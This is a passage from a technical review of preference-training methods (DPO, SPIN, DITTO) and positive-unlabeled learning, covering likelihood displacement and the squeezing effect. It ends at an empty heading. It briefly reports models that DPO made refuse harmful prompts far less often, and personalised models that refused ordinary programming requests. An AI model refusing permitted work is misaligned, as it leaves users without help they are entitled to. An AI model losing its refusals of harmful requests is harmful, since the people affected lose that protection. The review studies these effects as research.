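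$$R(f) = q\,\mathbb{E}_{p_+}[\ell_+] + (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_-}[\ell_-] = q\,\mathbb{E}_{p_+}[\ell_+] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell_-] - q\,\mathbb{E}_{p_+}[\ell_-].$$

The middle term on the right is the loss from treating every output as bad. The last term subtracts the part of that loss that comes from good outputs, estimated from the demonstrations. Replacing each expectation with an average over data gives an unbiased estimate of the risk.

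Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, first derived a simpler two-term version, which amounts to reweighting the naive labels. They showed that it works only for symmetric losses, where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ always sum to the same constant. The hinge loss is not symmetric, so an extra penalty remains. On handwritten zeros and sevens with a class prior of 0.9, a classifier trained with the hinge loss labelled everything positive and had an error of 9.92%, compared with 1.78% for a symmetric loss. The logistic loss in DPO and in most discriminators isn't symmetric either, so it needs all three terms rather than reweighting alone.

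The subtraction creates a problem of its own when the model is flexible. In truth, the last two terms together are the loss on bad outputs, which can't be negative. But a network that memorises its demonstrations can give them enormous scores, and the subtracted term then grows without limit. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, saw this happen when they trained a small network to separate even from odd digits with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. The estimated risk on the training data fell below zero while the risk on new digits went up. Their remedy is a floor:

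$$\tilde{R}(f) = q\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{p_+}[\ell_+] + \max\big\{0,\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\pi}[\ell_-] - q\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{p_+}[\ell_-]\big\}.$$

The hats mark averages over data. If the expression in braces falls too far below zero on a small batch, the algorithm takes a step that raises it again. This non-negative estimator has a small bias, which shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows. Language models can memorise individual demonstrations, so they need some protection of this kind.

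Researchers still build on these two estimators, as *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) does for cases where one class is rare. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Dist-PU*, found that with both estimators a network gradually classifies too many examples as negative during long training runs. They instead train the network so that its average score on the unlabelled pool equals the class prior. Giving every example the same score would also achieve this, so they add a term that pushes individual scores towards zero or one.

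*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) puts the three-term formula into the DPO loss. The training data are radiologists' reports, which often omit minor findings visible in the image. A separate model edits each draft report into two versions, one that mentions a given finding and one that omits it. If the radiologist mentioned the finding, the first version is preferred. If not, the pair counts as unlabelled. This setting is easier than open-ended chat because the two versions differ on a yes-or-no question that recurs across thousands of images, so a label on one image gives information about the others.

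### Where the class prior comes from

Every formula above contains $q$, which Kiryo and colleagues assume is known. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) explains why the data alone don't determine it: an example may lack a label because good examples are rare or because labels are rare, and both explanations fit the data equally well. Elkan and Noto can estimate the prior when the labelled examples are a subset of one sample, but they point out that this is impossible when labelled and unlabelled examples come from separate samples, as demonstrations and model outputs do.

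Estimators therefore need a further assumption, such as that some region of the data contains only good examples. According to Bekker and colleagues, the usual assumptions all favour the explanation that labels are rare. Under these assumptions, the estimate is in effect the largest $q$ for which $\pi(y) - q\,p_+(y)$ is nowhere negative. In the four-answer example, this is $0.30/0.50 = 0.60$ when A and B are demonstrated equally often, below the true 0.70, and 0.30 when A is the only demonstration.

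An estimate can be too low to use. Du Plessis and colleagues show that training with an estimate $\hat{q}$ is equivalent to ordinary classification with the effective class prior

$$\tilde{q} = \frac{2\hat{q} - q}{2\hat{q} - 2q + 1}.$$

At $\hat{q} = q/2$ this is zero, so successes stop counting, and below that point the method fails. For a true prior of 0.70 the limit is 0.35, and the estimate of 0.30 from A alone is below that. Small errors matter less when most outputs are good. An estimate that is 0.10 too low acts like 0.875 when the true prior is 0.90, but like zero when the true prior is 0.20.

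The prior rises during training because a better model writes more good answers. In the example, a fixed setting of 0.40 would work at the start but be useless once 80% of the outputs were good. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the prior should grow with the policy, but they keep it fixed and tune it like any other setting, which worked well in their robot simulations. They suggest a schedule or a running estimate for later work. Human graders could also measure the prior from a random sample of outputs each round. Grading 200 outputs would measure a prior near 0.70 to within about six percentage points, but it would bring back some of the judging that all-negative labelling was meant to avoid.

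Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) show in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* how much worse a learner can do without the prior $q$, here the fraction of outputs that are good. If none of the available classifiers is perfect, no learner can guarantee an error below $\max(q, 1-q)/\min(q, 1-q)$ times that of the best one, and they give an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to this factor. The factor is 1 when half the outputs are good, 2.3 when 70% are and 9 when 90% are. The best classifier's own error may shrink as the model improves, so the absolute error need not grow ninefold.

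### The correction applied to the four answers

Suppose now that a developer knows the class prior exactly and sets $q = 0.70$. The correction then treats $\pi(y) - q\,p_+(y)$ as the amount of bad output at each answer, using the answer's observed share of the demonstrations in place of $p_+(y)$. The table gives this implied negative mass for three datasets.

| Answer | Model's probability | Only A demonstrated | A and B demonstrated equally often | A and B demonstrated 3 to 4 |
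|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.05 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | +0.40 | +0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| D | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

Each column adds up to 0.30, the true share of bad outputs. The last dataset satisfies random labelling, so the correction is exact and puts all the negative mass on C and D. With A and B in equal numbers, the error is small. With A alone, the correction subtracts from A the whole 0.70 that belongs to A and B together. B keeps its full 0.40 and counts as the worst of the four answers, as it did under the naive labels.

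The floor of Kiryo and colleagues changes this result but does not fix it. For a classifier that can label each answer freely, with a loss of one per mistake, the estimated risk without the floor is lowest when only A counts as good. With the floor, five classifications tie for the lowest estimate: A alone, A with B, A with C, A with D, and A with both C and D. The correct one is now among them, but the loss does not favour it over the other four. Matching the average score to the class prior, as in *Dist-PU*, would single out B in this example because no other combination supplies the missing 0.40. But with thousands of possible answers, many groups would have the right total.

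Which case occurs depends on how the classifier generalises. If it represents A and B as the same kind of answer, say a polite apology with a new deadline, it can only accept or reject them together. Their combined negative mass is $0.70 - 0.70 = 0$, and the correction works. Mansouri and Ben-David analyse a rule whose result also depends on this. Among the classifiers that accept every demonstration, the rule picks the one that accepts the fewest outputs, and it needs no class prior if some available classifier is perfect. Under this rule, a classifier that can tell A from B accepts only A, while one that can't accepts both and rejects C and D. Xu and Denil concede in general terms that the choice of positives "is left up to the inductive bias of the classifier".

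Kou and colleagues avoid the subtraction by showing the student the teacher's answer, having it score its own samples against that answer, and training it to favour the samples with higher scores. The student can recognise B as good even if no demonstration resembles it, but only because its own judgement adds knowledge that the labels lack. Their theorem shows that the training signal preserves the order of the student's own scores, so it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking if the student judges badly.

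### Demonstrations are a selected sample

Most datasets have a single demonstration per prompt, so they resemble the column with A alone. Bekker and colleagues observe that labelled examples are often easier to obtain or more obviously positive. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) gives the example of an expert who browses the web for personal homepages to annotate. The expert's route through the web affects which homepages they find.

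The X-ray study directly tests what happens in that case. Kobayashi and colleagues compared images whose reports mention a finding with images whose reports omit it but in which radiologists later confirmed it. A statistical test detected a difference between the two groups for an enlarged heart, but not for fluid around the lungs or partly collapsed lung tissue. The correction improved the recovery of omitted findings for the three conditions combined, but for enlarged hearts it recovered no more than plain DPO. The failure occurred where the theory predicts it, but this is one condition out of three on 500 test images, so the result is suggestive at most.

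Bekker and colleagues replace the constant $c$ with a propensity $e(y) = P(s=1 \mid g=1, y)$, the probability that a good response like $y$ is labelled. If the propensity is 0.25, each labelled response represents four good ones, three of them unlabelled. Their estimator therefore counts the labelled response as four good examples and adds a bad example with weight −3. The result is unbiased if the propensities are correct. But propensities are as hard to identify as the class prior, since a response may lack a label because it is bad or because experts rarely write that way. To estimate them, Bekker and colleagues need the propensity to depend on fewer features than quality does. For example, if an expert's selection depended only on length, a developer could compare answers of equal length. Reweighting cannot help B in the dataset with A alone, because B has a propensity of zero and therefore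 no demonstrations to reweight.

Moderate selection causes limited errors in a ranking. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) covers scores that depend on an estimated quantity with a relative error of at most $\rho$. Two items keep their order if one is more than $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times as likely to be positive as the other. This threshold is 1.5 at $\rho = 0.2$ and grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1, so the guarantee disappears when selection is as severe as it is for B.

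Mansouri and Ben-David measure selection by a weight ratio $r$, the lowest ratio, across groups of answers, of a group's frequency among the demonstrations to its frequency among all good answers. If the expert underrepresents some kind of good answer tenfold, $r$ is 0.1. When a perfect classifier is available, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to $1/r$, so this expert would have to supply about ten times as many as a random sample would require. They prove that no method can do much better. If every demonstration is the same answer, $r$ is zero for a classifier that can single out that answer, and no number of demonstrations is enough. However, their upper bound counts only groups of answers on which two available classifiers disagree. A classifier that always gives answers A and B the same label has $r = 1$ even when the demonstrations contain only A.

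These bounds assume that the demonstrations are answers the model might write itself. Human experts also write answers that the model would practically never produce, and the bounds don't hold for those. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that the total number of examples needed can then grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, even if good and bad answers are well separated. In their worst case with 100 dimensions, no learner can reliably get below 5% error with fewer than several hundred trillion examples, though real data are rarely that difficult.

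*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) shows how to learn from labelled positives that look nothing like the positives of interest. The method uses a second unlabelled pool, drawn from the same source as the labelled positives. It first learns to pick out the negatives in that pool, then uses them to find the positives in the pool of interest. This requires the negatives to have the same distribution in both pools. That is plausible for the spam filters the paper tests, because the negatives are ordinary email, which changes slowly. For a language model, the second pool would have to contain good and bad answers by people like the expert, and their bad answers would have to resemble the model's. But people and models make different mistakes, and the model's mistakes change with every round of training.

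## The view that pushing outputs down is harmful even when the labels are right

The corrections for unlabelled data are meant to move the negative labels from good answers to bad ones. If they worked perfectly, training would push down only the bad answers, C and D. Some researchers think this would still be risky, because a loss that penalises C determines how far C's probability falls but not which answers gain that probability.

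### Where the removed probability goes

A language model gives every possible next token a score $z$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The four answers can stand in for four tokens. A gradient step of size one that lowers the log probability of C changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_C = -(1 - p_C), \qquad \Delta z_k = p_k \quad \text{for every other answer } k.$$

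C's score falls by 0.75. The other scores rise in proportion to the probability each answer already has, by 0.40 for B but only 0.05 for D. The softmax denominator grows by a factor whose logarithm is 0.16, so an answer gains probability only if its score rises by more than 0.16. B therefore gains the most, and D loses probability although nobody penalised it.

| Answer | Start | C pushed down | D pushed down | A preferred to C | A preferred to B |
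|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.30 | 0.345 | 0.302 | 0.601 | 0.646 |
| B (good) | 0.40 | 0.509 | 0.445 | 0.295 | 0.117 |
| C (poor) | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.239 | 0.068 | 0.198 |
| D (nonsense) | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.040 |

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that the penalised answer always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains it. The effect is worse if the model already concentrates its probability on a few answers, or if the penalised answer was already unlikely. Pushing down D, for example, lowers D's probability by only 0.036 but raises B's by 0.045, partly at C's expense. The most likely answer is good here, but if it had been poor, correct labels on C and D would have made the model worse.

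A preference pair also pushes another answer up. When both answers compete at the same position in the text, the $p_k$ terms cancel, and one unit step adds 1 to the preferred score and subtracts 1 from the dispreferred one. Preferring A to B then leaves B, a good answer, less likely than C, a poor one. Even when the pair is A and C, correctly labelled, B loses 26% of its probability, as does D. The negative label doesn't cause that loss, since a supervised step of the same size on A alone would lower B's probability further, to 0.24.

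A model can also minimise the DPO loss while distributing probability arbitrarily among responses that are missing from the dataset, as Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If the data compare only A with C, a model that writes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.60, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05 has the same loss as one with probabilities 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.90, because the ratio of A to C is 3 in both. If D is nonsense, the second model writes nonsense 90% of the time. Sampling the negatives from the model reduces this freedom, because an answer the model writes often will soon appear in the data. Kim and colleagues recommend repeated sampling partly for this reason.

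### How an update on one response changes others

In the table, each answer has its own adjustable score. A neural network computes all its scores from the same parameters, so an update on one response also moves the scores of others, including responses to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one small step as

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A\, K\, G,$$

where $x_o$ is the example they observe and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores of the example being trained on. For supervised fine-tuning it equals the model's probabilities minus the target. $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a change made for the training example carries over to the observed one. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log probability. In a network that reads handwritten digits, training on a 4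 also makes the network slightly more inclined to read a 9 as a 4, because it represents the two shapes similarly.

Ren and Sutherland trained language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, and tracked the probability of many kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. During supervised fine-tuning, paraphrases of the demonstration first gained probability along with it and later lost some. Demonstrations for other training questions kept gaining probability as answers to the current question. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another.

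Under DPO, nearly everything the researchers tracked became less probable, including the preferred responses and their paraphrases. Similarity still mattered, because the probability of paraphrases fell more slowly for preferred responses than for dispreferred ones. To find out where the probability had gone, they summed the log probabilities of the model's most probable token at every position in each preferred response. That sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, whereas supervised fine-tuning had raised the log probability of the preferred responses themselves from −130 to −90. DPO had thus mostly strengthened what was already most probable under the model, which they think may explain why heavily trained models repeat themselves.

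The cancellation in the table requires both responses to have the same preceding text, so it is compatible with the squeezing effect. After the first token where a demonstration and a model output differ, every downward push applies in a context that only the model output contains, and no upward push at the same position offsets it. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and leave how it interacts with squeezing to later work.

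Later work mostly narrows down where the harm arises. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to easy negatives (responses to which the model already assigns low probability) rather than to preference training as such. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, along which negative updates make errors grow fastest. As a remedy, it uses an existing training method that favours flatter regions of the loss.

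### When the preferred response itself becomes less likely

With separate scores, as in the table, the preferred answer can only gain from a pair. With shared parameters it can lose. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the condition for one small DPO step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The preferred response loses probability if

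$$g_w \cdot g_l > \lVert g_w \rVert^2 .$$

The left side measures how much pushing down the dispreferred response also lowers the preferred response's probability, and the right side measures how much the direct upward push on the preferred response raises it. The dispreferred response's probability then falls even further, so the loss still decreases.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Earlier researchers had attributed the fall to long responses or to conflicts between many training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers, using a different prompt in each of ten runs. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes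 to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of Yes rose.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose the model places words on a single scale of agreement, with Yes at 1, No at −1 and Never at −1.5, and scores each word by multiplying its position by an internal state $h$. The only way to raise No relative to Never is to increase $h$. Raising $h$ by 0.5 lowers the score of No by 0.5 and that of Never by 0.75, but it raises Yes by 0.5. Real models use thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues prove a similar result. The words whose vectors align most with the difference between the preferred and dispreferred words gain the most, and that difference can point away from both.

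For longer responses, they derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

which has the same form as the gradient condition but needs only a single pass through the model. They ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by this score and trained separately on five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. The higher a group's scores, the more its preferred responses fell, without exception. In the low-scoring groups, the preferred responses gained. The number of words two responses had in common predicted very little.

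Their most worrying result comes from safety training. They took prompts that a model should refuse, sampled two answers to each from the model, and used a judge model to rank refusals above other answers. The models already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, which a reward model ranked. DPO on these pairs cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. No pair ranked a compliant answer above a refusal, though some compared two compliant answers. Ranking one refusal above another was enough to lower the refusal rate, since it also fell when they trained only on pairs with two refusals.

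Kim and colleagues found that training on one example can also affect responses in others. After one step on a single pair, the preferred response and a response close in meaning to it gained probability, while the dispreferred response lost probability. After one step on many pairs, many of the preferred responses lost probability, because pushing one response down also lowered similar responses in other examples. This can't fully explain displacement, since Razin and colleagues found it with a single prompt, but it may explain why larger datasets make it worse.

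### Changes to the data and the loss

If similar pairs cause the damage, the simplest remedy is to leave them out. Razin and colleagues trained on only the least similar 5% of safety pairs, as measured by length-adjusted CHES, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised term on the preferred responses also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Jian and colleagues give supervised learning a larger role. Their bilevel method requires preference training to keep the supervised loss close to its minimum, and adds a penalty when the dispreferred response has the larger gradient.

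Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause in the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. The KL divergence is one of a family of measures

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right),$$

with $f(t) = t \log t$. They prove that the DPO loss would be the same if this sum covered only the responses in the dataset. Probability could then move to any other response without a penalty, and the penalty on each response in the dataset would be lowest at the ratio $t$ where $f$ has its minimum. For the KL divergence that ratio is $1/e$, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the best solution to this narrower problem leaves every response in the dataset, preferred ones included,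 with at most 37% of its original probability.

To avoid this, $f$ needs its minimum at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues choose $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, whose minimum is at exactly 1, and call the resulting loss SquaredPO. It works like DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each response, and that $\beta$ doubles when the response has lost half its probability. This removes one reason for the preferred response's probability to fall but doesn't guarantee that it rises. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

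Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, keep the DPO loss but weaken the push against a response once it has become unlikely. They multiply the dispreferred response's log ratio by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. At $s = 0.20$ the gate is almost fully open, at 0.10 it is half open, and at 0.05 it lets through less than 8%. The training algorithm treats $g$ as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by manipulating the gate.

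Several fixes were compared on a model with 410 million parameters. Extended fine-tuning, proposed by Ren and Sutherland, trains the model on both responses before DPO so that the dispreferred one is no longer unlikely. DPO-Shift scales down the dispreferred term equally for all pairs, IPO trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO ties each implicit reward to a target value. The table gives changes in log probability since supervised fine-tuning.

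| Method | Margin between the two responses | Preferred response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| DPO with the gate | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The two methods with the largest margins also suppressed unrelated responses the most, so a growing margin is weak evidence that training is going well. Extended fine-tuning did not help the preferred response, but it did slow the fall of other responses, as Ren and Sutherland had claimed it would. Cal-DPO's results were close to those of the gated version, even though it has no gate. Limiting how far the scores can move seems to matter more than how the limit is imposed.

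### Whether the outputs get worse

A preferred response can lose a lot of probability without users noticing. A text with a log probability of −130, typical of Ren and Sutherland's preferred responses before fine-tuning, would turn up about once in $10^{56}$ samples, so users would never see it even before its log probability fell by another 12. The effect on users depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many general-purpose assistants, so displacement is probably often benign in that setting. The SquaredPO result also suggests this, because SquaredPO reduces displacement but did not clearly beat DPO, as it should have if displacement did much harm there.

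The damage is easier to see in arithmetic because most answers are wrong. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 from a small Qwen model and labelled five correct and five incorrect ones. The model's most likely answer was in neither group. DPO raised the correct answers and lowered the incorrect ones, as intended, but it also raised that most likely answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model scored 36.3% before training and 44.3% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then lowered the score to 35.4%, while the bilevel method reached 49.3%. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, DPO lowered the score only from 50.5% to 49.6%.

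Sampling the dispreferred responses from the current model should soften the squeezing effect, because the model rarely gives such responses low probability. Ren and Sutherland cite the better results of on-policy methods as support, but they did not track probabilities during on-policy DPO. The later *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to a reinforcement learning method that samples new responses for every update, and uses a score to flag harmful tokens in advance. On-policy sampling is not enough by itself. Razin and colleagues sampled their refusal pairs from the same model they trained, although they did so only once, before training began.

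### From labelled pairs to demonstrations

In all of these experiments, the preferred response came from a labelled dataset, a judge, a known correct answer or an assignment by the experimenters, not from a rule that ranks demonstrations above the model's own outputs. For SPIN, Ren and Sutherland's paper only sketches which way the updates should push. The softmax arithmetic and the gradient condition apply in full to SPIN and SODA because they use the same loss, but the size of the harm may differ.

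At the start of a SPIN round, the expected update is a supervised step even in a network with shared parameters, so demonstrations gain probability on average. Displacement can begin only later, as the model moves away from the one that generated the samples. SPIN samples only once per round, so there is plenty of time for this to happen. SODA is more prone to displacement because its samples are generated before the warm-up and are already out of date at the first DPO step.

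Displacement is probably less likely in early rounds, because a human demonstration usually differs more from a model's output than two outputs of the same model differ from each other, which should keep CHES low. It probably becomes more likely as the model learns to write like the demonstrator and the pairs become more alike. Razin and colleagues also found that pairs with a longer dispreferred response tend to have a high CHES, so displacement could occur from the first round if a wordy model is trained on terse demonstrations.

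In the only safety result with real demonstrations, a team at Bilibili ranked human-written refusals above its model's own replies, and the model then refused too often. The models of Razin and colleagues refused too seldom, probably because most pairs in their study contained two refusals, whereas the human refusals at Bilibili were often paired with replies that answered the question. The side effect thus depends on how the two responses in a pair differ, and a study of judged pairs is a poor guide to how someone else's demonstrations differ from their model's outputs.

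The fixes may not carry over to SPIN either. If the tokens of a 256-token sampled response start with a geometric mean probability of 0.6, the response's log probability has to fall by about 460 before Mouiche and Bahi's gate is half closed. That is more than twice the margin of about 190 estimated earlier for a SPIN run, so with its default threshold the gate would hardly have closed. A developer could check whether the gate was needed by recording the log probabilities of the demonstrations and of the model's most probable tokens during a SPIN round, as Ren and Sutherland did for DPO.

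## The view that the contrast is worth having when demonstrations are few

Someone who wants a model to write emails in their own style might supply five examples, whereas SPIN used 50,000. With so few examples, the model memorises the texts if supervised fine-tuning runs for long, and may keep its usual assistant style if training stops early. Shaikh and colleagues designed DITTO for this situation, arguing that a handful of texts can produce as many comparisons as training needs.

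### From seven texts to a thousand comparisons

DITTO starts with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, which the team stopped once the training loss was near 1, before the model had memorised the demonstrations. The resulting model, $\pi_0$, also serves as the reference model and stays fixed from then on. Training then alternates between two steps. The current model $\pi_t$ writes several responses to each demonstrated prompt, which form the set $D_t$. DPO then updates the model on comparisons drawn from the ranking

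$$D_E \succeq D_t \succeq D_{t-1} \succeq \dots \succeq D_0,$$

where $D_E$ is the set of demonstrations and $\succeq$ means "ranks at least as high as". In each batch, 70% of the comparisons rank a demonstration above a response from the current model. Another 20% rank a demonstration above a response from an older checkpoint (replay), and the last 10% rank a newer checkpoint's response above an older one's.

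The main experiments used seven demonstrations per author and ten samples per demonstration, with new samples drawn every ten updates. Training ran for 40 updates of about 24 comparisons each, so seven demonstrations yielded 280 samples and about 960 comparisons. This took 15 minutes, compared with two for supervised fine-tuning.

Shaikh and colleagues include comparisons between checkpoints because ranking only the demonstrations above model outputs "decreases the likelihood of the LM everywhere except at expert demonstrations", which invites overfitting when there are few of them. This is a fair description of the sampled responses, which lose every comparison, but it can't be literally true of all responses, because probabilities sum to one and responses that were never sampled can gain. With the full ranking, a response from the second round loses to the demonstration but beats one from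 the first round, so its implicit reward should end up between the two. The upward push is small, though, because every comparison pushes some model response down and only one in ten pushes another up.

The ranking also assumes that each checkpoint is better than the last. Shaikh and colleagues say they can't guarantee this, and in their measurements performance dipped by 3.4% in the second round before it rose. Some of the comparisons between checkpoints therefore probably ranked the worse output higher.

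### Better on average

The other 90% of the comparisons rest on the premise that no policy has a higher average reward than the expert. Shaikh and colleagues define the expert as the policy with the highest average reward, so the premise is true by definition. In the four-answer example, suppose a good answer earns a reward of 1 and a bad one 0. The expert then averages 1 and the model 0.70. The premise holds, but 70% of the model's answers are as good as the demonstration.

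An average may still be enough to make the first update an improvement. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, work out how one DPO step changes a user's expected satisfaction. If the gradients for the two responses are nearly orthogonal and about equally long, the change at the start of training is roughly

$$\delta \approx \frac{C\beta}{2}\,(q^+ - q^-),$$

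where $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the quality of the preferred and dispreferred response for that user and $C$ is a positive constant. A false negative that is exactly as good as the demonstration contributes nothing, and one that is better does harm. Averaged over many pairs, only the gap between the two averages remains, and the premise says that this gap isn't negative. Jin and colleagues use the formula to choose pairs and don't draw this conclusion. They also assume that both responses come from the reference model, which a human demonstration doesn't.

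The approximation fails when answers compete directly for probability. Suppose the model writes the good answer A 5% of the time, the good answer B 90% and the poor answer C 5%, and A is the only demonstration. The expert is still better on average, since all of its answers are good, compared with 95% of the model's. But if each answer has its own score, a small first step takes probability from B and gives 71% of it to A and 29% to C. The share of good answers falls because the model already favored a good answer that was not demonstrated. Supervised fine-tuning takes the same first step, so leaving out the negatives would not help.

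Shaikh and colleagues also state a condition under which DITTO produces better text than the demonstrations. The condition is an algebraic rearrangement of that conclusion, so it doesn't show that training ever produces better text. If training did, DITTO would still rank the demonstrations above that text.

### What the experiments found

The benchmarks cover ten students writing emails and blog posts and ten journalists writing news articles. The team trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B for each author. GPT-4 then compared two outputs with a real text by the author and chose the one that resembled it more. When GPT-4 chose between two human-written texts instead, it picked the one by the right author 82% of the time.

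In a separate study, 16 people, many of them PhD students, wrote two demonstrations for each of two email prompts, with a GPT-4 draft they could edit or ignore. They then compared outputs for two new prompts without knowing which method had produced them, and gave 320 judgments in all. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won against the others.

| Method | Students' texts | News articles | 16-person study |
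|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 | – |
| Mistral 7B with the demonstrations in its prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 | – |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote | – | – | 46.9 |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, DITTO leads supervised fine-tuning by about 12 points, SPIN by 20, GPT-4 with examples by 18 and Mistral with examples by 33. (One passage in the paper gives the gap to SPIN as 9.3 points, which doesn't match the paper's own results.) But DITTO came first for only five of the ten students, and on their texts its advantage over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant. Supervised fine-tuning's results for these students ranged from 18% to 86%, so part of DITTO's benefit may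 be that it fails less badly.

The comparison with SPIN is a little unfair, because SPIN's developers meant it for datasets thousands of times larger. It does tell us which design choices matter with little data. When Shaikh and colleagues changed one part of DITTO at a time on the students' texts, the win rate fell from 70.1% to

- 68.1% without comparisons between checkpoints,
- 63.6% without replay,
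- 57.3% with all samples drawn at the start, and
- 45.8% with a reference model that moves along with the policy, as in SPIN.

The part meant to stop training from pushing everything down adds only two points, while keeping the reference model fixed adds 24. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that replacing the reference model leads to overfitting. A likely mechanism is that each replacement resets all implicit rewards to zero, so pairs the model already ranks correctly regain their full weight and training pushes them apart again.

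Using ten samples per demonstration instead of two raised the win rate by 21% in relative terms and reduced the variation in results between authors. A similar effect is expected from Gutmann and Hyvärinen's noise-contrastive theory, since more noise samples make the estimate steadier. The gains levelled off beyond ten samples. No variant removed the false negatives, so these experiments can't show whether filtering them out would have helped.

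One member of the research team also wrote demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of model outputs to test whether ordinary preference data could replace demonstrations. DPO on those pairs performed worse than DITTO on four demonstrations, even when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. This comparison covers only one person, whose taste the model had to learn from scratch. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each user's taste as a mixture of reward functions that all users share, and estimates the mixture for a new user from only ten responses.

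The specialised models lost general ability. Some refused to write programs, replying, for example, "I have no idea how to write code." One randomly chosen student's model solved 13% of the problems on the programming test HumanEval, down from 31%. The loss disappeared when a router sent programming tasks to the original model, which is possible because DITTO's changes sit in a small add-on to the network. Shaikh and colleagues report no such test for supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the negatives caused the loss. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports no loss of other capabilities from a method without preference labels, but it trained on large collections of ordinary conversations, which is much less likely to harm other abilities than training on seven texts by one person.

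### When a downward push helps

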